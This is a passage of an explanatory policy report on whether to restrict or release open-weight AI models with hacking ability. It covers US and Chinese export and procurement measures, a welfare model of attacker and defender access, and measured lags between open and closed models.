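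The unpublished framework of August 2026 continued this policy. It excludes open models, and people briefed on it told Axios that it explicitly doesn't restrict those models after release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering including open-weight models later. For now, a developer could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, but it would give up its own control over the model.

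The Chinese models that compete with American ones are mostly beyond the framework's reach. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). The framework is voluntary, so it works on companies that want good relations with the US government, and Moonshot and Alibaba, which make Kimi and Qwen, have little reason to want that.

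On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed limiting the use of these models instead. They warned in a report that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, effective and easy to adapt. The chairs wanted to keep them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

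The NTIA had asked what others might do with weights that Americans published, while the chairs were worried about Americans depending on weights published by others. Depending on a model can be risky even if the model is useless to criminals, for example if it contains hidden faults or its developer stops improving it. Banning the model from sensitive work could reduce that risk but would not stop criminals from downloading it.

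### China's draft export controls

China, whose companies publish the strongest open-weight models, may also restrict AI exports. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft controls would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs.

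China's approach would let a company earn money from foreign users while keeping the technology in China. This is almost the reverse of the American directive against Anthropic, which cut foreigners off from models that never left the company's servers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that preventing misuse was one of its aims.

China's new export rules exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The exemption protects weights that anyone can already download, such as Kimi K3's. New models have less certain protection, because even a simplified licence could let officials delay or refuse a release. If they did, China would be controlling its developers' open weights in a way that American officials have so far declined to adopt for American developers.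 Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### What a government can do once weights are abroad

All these measures work best on a company that a government can fine, search or refuse to do business with. They lose most of their effect once copies of the weights are on computers in other countries.

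| Measure | Hosted model | Open weights already abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Required reports | The developer must keep its information current or face fines | The developer may still owe reports, but people running copies usually don't |
| Government testing | Results can delay a release or lead to better safeguards | Testers can download the model and warn people, but can't change the copies |
| Customer approval | The provider can admit or remove each customer | No effect on people who have the files |
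| Export control | The provider can block foreign users or shut the service | Too late for published weights, though it could stop the developer's next model |
| Procurement ban | Agencies and their contractors stop using the service | Agencies and contractors stop using the model, while everyone else can continue |

American export rules generally don't apply to technology that is already public. Even if Congress changed this, officials would have to find private copies of a released model in countries that might not help. They could more easily order an American website to remove the model's files or an American cloud company to stop running it, but this would inconvenience ordinary users more than a foreign intelligence service with its own processors.

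Restricting hosted American models may also make foreign open-weight models more attractive. After the June directive, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that Chinese models, especially those with open weights, would be "an attractive back-up" for some uses. A company in Germany that lost Fable 5 for 18 days because of a decision in Washington has a reason to keep a model that the US government can't switch off. After Kimi K3's launch, Sacks warned that the rest of the world wouldn't follow American rules if those rules held American companies back. He was arguing against restrictions in general, but his argument is strongest when a foreign model can do the same job.

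A procurement ban avoids some of these problems because the government doesn't have to find every copy. It can write the ban into contracts and check whether suppliers comply. But a contractor may not know that a product it bought includes a Chinese model, especially if someone has fine-tuned and renamed the model. The House chairs warned that removing such models later would take years, so they wanted to act before more companies came to depend on them.

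## Whom a delay slows down

Developers and governments restrict a model mainly to give defenders time to prepare. But restriction also keeps the model from most defenders, and some attackers can find an equivalent elsewhere. Commey built a welfare model, a mathematical comparison of benefits and harms to society over time, to work out when restriction is still worthwhile.

### Four policies and three groups

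The comparison starts with a laboratory that already has a dual-use AI model and must choose one of four policies:

| Policy | Who gets the model | Main drawbacks in the welfare model |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Users of a hosted or gated service | Reaches few defenders, and the provider may fail or abuse its power |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders now, everyone else later | Delays the benefits of wider access |
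| Open weights with safeguards | Everyone now, with default refusals | Nobody can recall the weights, and the refusals hinder some honest work |
| Open weights with few safeguards | Everyone now | Nobody can recall the weights, and casual misuse is easiest |

Three groups respond to the choice of whether to delay a model's release. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies or organised gangs, have the means to look for alternatives if they can't get the model. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. The defenders are the many separate organisations and software maintainers who could use the model for protection.

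Under controlled access, skilled attackers and defenders both look for a substitute, another model good enough for the same task. They might build one, steal the weights, distill the hosted model, buy access through a reseller or wait for a competitor to publish. Commey gives each group a yearly rate of success, written λS for skilled attackers and λD for defenders. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so a group with a rate of 2 waits half a year. The rates of independent routes add up, so closing one route does little to slow a group that has faster ones.

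In the paper's illustrative baseline, attackers succeed at a rate λS of 0.95 per year and defenders at a rate λD of 0.70, so attackers search for about 13 months on average before they succeed and defenders for about 17. The rates stay constant, so a group that has searched for a year is no more likely to succeed next month than one that started yesterday.

### Who has access for longer

Commey measures the time each group can expect to have a substitute, counting later years for less than earlier ones. If λ is a group's rate and ρ is the yearly discount rate, its expected access time under restriction is:

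λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

With the baseline discount rate of 0.35, restricted release gives skilled attackers 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90. Immediate release would give both groups 2.86, so restriction reduces access by 0.77 discounted years for the attackers and 0.95 for the defenders.

Access time increases with λ, the rate at which a group finds substitutes. Restriction therefore gives attackers more access time than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster (λS > λD). If defenders find them faster, they have the advantage.

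The same rates show whom a release would help most after a given time. After one year of restriction, there is a 39% chance that the skilled attackers still have no substitute and a 50% chance that the defenders have none. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it then can be expected to help the defenders more, because they are more likely to lack a substitute. If the attackers' rate (λS) were 0.2 and the defenders' rate (λD) were 1.5, the release could instead be expected to help the attackers about 3.7 times as much as the defenders.

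### Why faster attackers don't settle the question

Even if restricting a model delays defenders more than attackers, it still delays attackers, which may be worth the loss to defenders. Releasing the model narrows the gap between the two groups but makes more capability available for both attack and defence.

The model may also be more useful for attack than for defense. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers. After a year, release still adds slightly more to the attackers' capability than to the defenders'.

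Opportunistic attackers are the strongest reason for caution, because they have few ways to get a substitute and a public release gives them nearly the whole capability at once. Nobody can recall the weights if the harm proves worse than expected. But a release can also bring in defenders who know software, languages or local systems that a small selected group would overlook. It also has benefits unrelated to security, such as privacy and competition.

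In a simplified version of the welfare model, the faster attackers can find substitutes for what is withheld, the stronger the case for release, because restriction hinders them less. Release may become the better policy above some rate of substitution. But if opportunistic misuse is severe enough, controlled access remains better however quickly skilled attackers find substitutes. If the benefits of openness are large enough, release can be better even when skilled attackers have no substitute.

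The case for withholding a model is weakest when the concern is a state that already has an equivalent one. Keeping the model private does not reduce what that state can do, and it may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Withholding could still be right, but only if the opportunistic misuse and lasting harm it prevents outweigh the loss to defenders.

### The chance that a window works

A defender-first window gives defenders a head start only if they finish deploying protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey uses μ for the rate at which selected defenders deploy protection. The baseline is 2.5 a year, which means deployment takes about five months on average.

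The chance of success follows from these rates. The probability that defenders finish at about time t is proportional to μe^(−μt), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute by then is e^(−λSt). Multiplying the two and adding up the results for every moment until the window closes, after τ years, gives:

μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. The table shows the formula's results for the baseline rates and for a much less favourable example from the paper, in which defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months.

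| Length of window | Baseline (μ = 2.5, λS = 0.95) | Slow defenders, fast attackers (μ = 0.5, λS = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 2% |
| 90 days | 42% | 7% |
| 264 days | 66% | 11% |
| One year | 70% | 11% |
| No end date | 72% | 11% |

The announced delay for GLM-5.3's weights was two weeks, and the wait for the largest GPT-2 was 264 days. At the baseline rates, a two-week window nearly always ends before defenders are ready. Making defenders twice as fast would raise the window's chance of success from 9.0% to 17%, while making attackers twice as fast would lower it only to 8.8%. In the less favourable example, a longer window hardly helps because attackers usually finish first.

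Commey assumed these percentages to illustrate the argument, so they don't estimate how well either real delay worked. People other than defenders also had some access during both delays. Anyone could download the smaller versions of GPT-2 during the staged release, and ordinary customers could use GLM-5.3 as a hosted service from the first day. An attacker among those customers might not have needed a substitute, though they would have had to get past the service's safeguards.

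The formula also assumes that selected defenders never leak the model. Outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, which shows how quickly that assumption can fail. The formula also describes one typical deployment, so a success doesn't mean that everyone at risk is protected.

Some of the simplifications make a window look less useful than it is. The calculation leaves out defenders outside the selected group who find their own substitutes. It also counts a patch that arrives a day after public release as a failure, although that patch could still stop most later attacks.

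Commey recommends tying a defender-first release to results, such as tested patches and protected systems. A developer following this advice would have to check that its partners had finished before publishing the weights. It might also need a deadline, since a slow partner could otherwise delay the release for everyone else.

### How the best policy changes with the assumptions

Commey gives each policy a welfare score that combines benefits, misuse and lasting losses. With the baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores highest, slightly ahead of open weights with safeguards. Controlled access comes third and open weights with few safeguards last. The length of the window depends on assumed values and is close to the two-year limit Commey set, so it is not a recommendation.

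To test how much the assumptions mattered, the paper then varied 13 of them together and compared the policies under 2,048 combinations of values. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and open weights with few safeguards in 6.8%.

The 43.6% means that one policy won at 893 of the chosen combinations. These shares are not probabilities, because nobody knows how likely each combination is in the real world. With wider ranges for the same 13 inputs, controlled access won at 32.3% of the combinations, and with narrower ranges at 7.7%. Many results were also close. Of the window's 642 wins, 118 were by less than 0.01 on the welfare scale, while the typical margin across all combinations was 0.227.

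It is more informative to see which assumptions favour each policy:

| Assumption | Change, from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest | Effect on how often a policy wins |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which skilled attackers find substitutes | Slow to fast | Controlled access falls from 25.3% to 12.9% |
| Harm from opportunistic misuse | Low to high | Controlled access rises from 2.5% to 38.2% |
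| Extra benefits of wider access | Small to large | Controlled access falls from 31.5% to 6.5% |
| Protection gained when many defenders take part | Small to large | Open weights with safeguards rise from 26.8% to 60.4% |

Two people who agree about how fast attackers find substitutes could still disagree about release if one expects widespread amateur fraud and the other expects thousands of volunteers to repair software.

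Some assumptions favour openness from the start. In the baseline, controlled access has only 18% of the defensive reach of open weights, and the window has 48%. Open weights also bring the largest general benefits, followed by the window and then controlled access. The tests changed the size of these differences but not their order. Commey calls this order the most consequential structural assumption. If a hosted service can reach most defenders, controlled access should do better than the headline shares suggest.

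The results for safeguards also depend on assumptions. In the baseline, default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defensive work 13% less effective, while skilled attackers remove them easily. Safeguards are still worth including under those conditions. If they deterred few people and blocked a lot of honest security work, publishing the model with fewer safeguards could be better.

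### What the laboratory gains

A laboratory may restrict a model more than is good for the public, because it benefits from controlled access whether or not the restriction improves security. Controlled access brings in subscriptions and usage data, and it keeps customers dependent on the provider. The laboratory also doesn't bear most of the loss from attacks on others that excluded defenders could have prevented.

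Some laboratories may instead release more than they should. Publishing weights can attract developers, establish a technical standard or undercut a competitor's paid product. If criminals misuse the model, most of the harm falls on their victims. Commey argues that weak liability encourages such releases by letting laboratories ignore much of that harm.

Someone reviewing a laboratory's decision should count the laboratory's profits separately from the public's gains and losses, but the laboratory's business model doesn't show that its safety argument is wrong. Cloud companies also have interests in the debate, and they can make money from both hosted models and open weights.

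### How far open models trail closed ones

The closest available measure of how long a restriction might last is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. AISI's July estimate for hacking skills was four to seven months. AISI compared each open-weight model with the earlier closed model that performed most similarly and counted the months between their releases.

The lower figure came from 70 short tests of individual skills, such as finding flaws in a website or breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. The higher figure came from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 matched the older Opus 4.5. AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag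 may be a little shorter.

Later comparisons used different tests. CAISI (2026) compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on hacking and on overall ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry assessed GLM-5.3 using an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many security tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results from three new simulated networks with stronger defences. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared general ability rather than hacking, by looking up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score.

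| Open-weight model | What the testers compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on simulated networks | About 5 months, from the release dates | AISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days when the weights came out | Raschka |

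The measured lag depends heavily on the test. Barry's figure for GLM-5.3 is six to seven months, while CAISI's September assessment put the same model about four months behind American systems. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026, longer than Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A figure like Raschka's also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on that measure, and 29 of those days had passed since its weights came out.

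Openly available models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. In December AISI thought the gap had broadly held since July, but openly available models had become much better at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June, though neither completed the hardest network. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern on long simulated attacks. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model had completed any of them. Closed models began to do so in early 2026, and the open-weight Kimi K3 later did too.

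### Why the lag is not an attacker's delay

The five months from these tests may be too long to use in the formula as the attackers' average wait, because skilled attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight model. They may already use a hosted model through a stolen account or a reseller, or steal the weights. For some attackers the delay could be close to zero.

Other attackers will take longer than the lag suggests. Downloading Kimi K3 is free, but running it takes far more hardware than most people have. An attacker also has to choose a target, get into its systems and avoid detection, and a model may help with only some of this work. But a weaker model may be good enough if it is cheap. AISI estimated that one long network test cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but a criminal could try it on many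 targets for the price of one attempt with Opus.

Firefox's developers publish corrected code before the update reaches users, so attackers can study the correction and try to work out the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports an experiment at Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 turned such corrections into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. In one attack, visiting a malicious website was enough to let the attacker take files from the visitor's computer. An attacker would still have had to set up the website and get people to visit it.

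Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that finding a way to exploit a flaw is only one step towards causing harm. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert had seen little public evidence that much had changed, and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. In October, a wave of serious flaws came to light and more hacks were reported. Lambert largely stood by the argument but became less comfortable with the word "fine". More reported flaws could mean that defenders are finding them, that attackers are, or both.

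The lag also can't show whether attackers or defenders find substitutes faster. Anyone can download an open-weight model on the day it comes out, so both groups gain access at once. For the calculations, Commey assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, and acknowledges that this rules out such shared events. If open-weight releases are the main source of substitutes, λS and λD may be nearly equal. The important difference would then be how quickly each group can put the same model to use.

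People in the field disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue of Hugging Face says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week but a hospital can't. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI would favour attackers, at least in the short term. Delangue's point applies best to defences that one company can update for all its customers, and Papadatos's to organisations that must test and install each change themselves. The Firefox attacks support Papadatos on one point, because a fix can help attackers before it reaches users.

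### What would have to be measured

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured well enough to use in a release decision. For most of them, the public evidence is indirect or comes from a single case:

| What a reviewer needs to know | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How long skilled attackers take to find a substitute | The lag of open-weight models on tests | Theft, resellers and the time needed to use a model |
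| How long defenders take, and what it costs them | Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 during its breach | Defenders with less money and expertise |
| How long defenders take to turn access into working protection | 75 patches for 530 serious flaws reported six weeks into Project Glasswing | How many users had installed the patches |
| How many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do | No reliable count | Records of use on private machines |
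| How much protection wider access adds, and whether attack or defence is cheaper | Individual successes on both sides | A comparison of similar groups with and without access |
| How often hosted models refuse honest security work, and how long an exemption takes | The refusals that Hugging Face met, and Anthropic's target of two days for basic defensive access | Refusal rates and actual waiting times |

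Some of this data would be fairly easy to collect. Providers already know how many security professionals apply for exemptions and how long they wait. Organisers of a defender-first window could ask members to report when they install a patch as well as when they receive the model. Collecting data on attackers is much harder, because the most capable ones try not to leave evidence. Investigators might learn something from the models and accounts they find after an arrest or a breach, but only about the attackers they catch.

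Reviewers would also have to say which attackers they mean. A spy agency and a three-person criminal group could both count as skilled, but they would find substitutes at very different speeds. With the attacker profile that Zhang proposes, a reviewer could estimate a separate rate for each.

Commey suggests that developers put these estimates in a release memorandum. It would name the groups affected and the period covered, give each group's chance of having a similar capability with and without the release, and explain the evidence. It would also list events after which developers should reopen the decision, such as a new foreign open-weight model, a sharp fall in running costs or a failure to deploy promised patches. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to reconsider its limits on Mythos-class models when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November.
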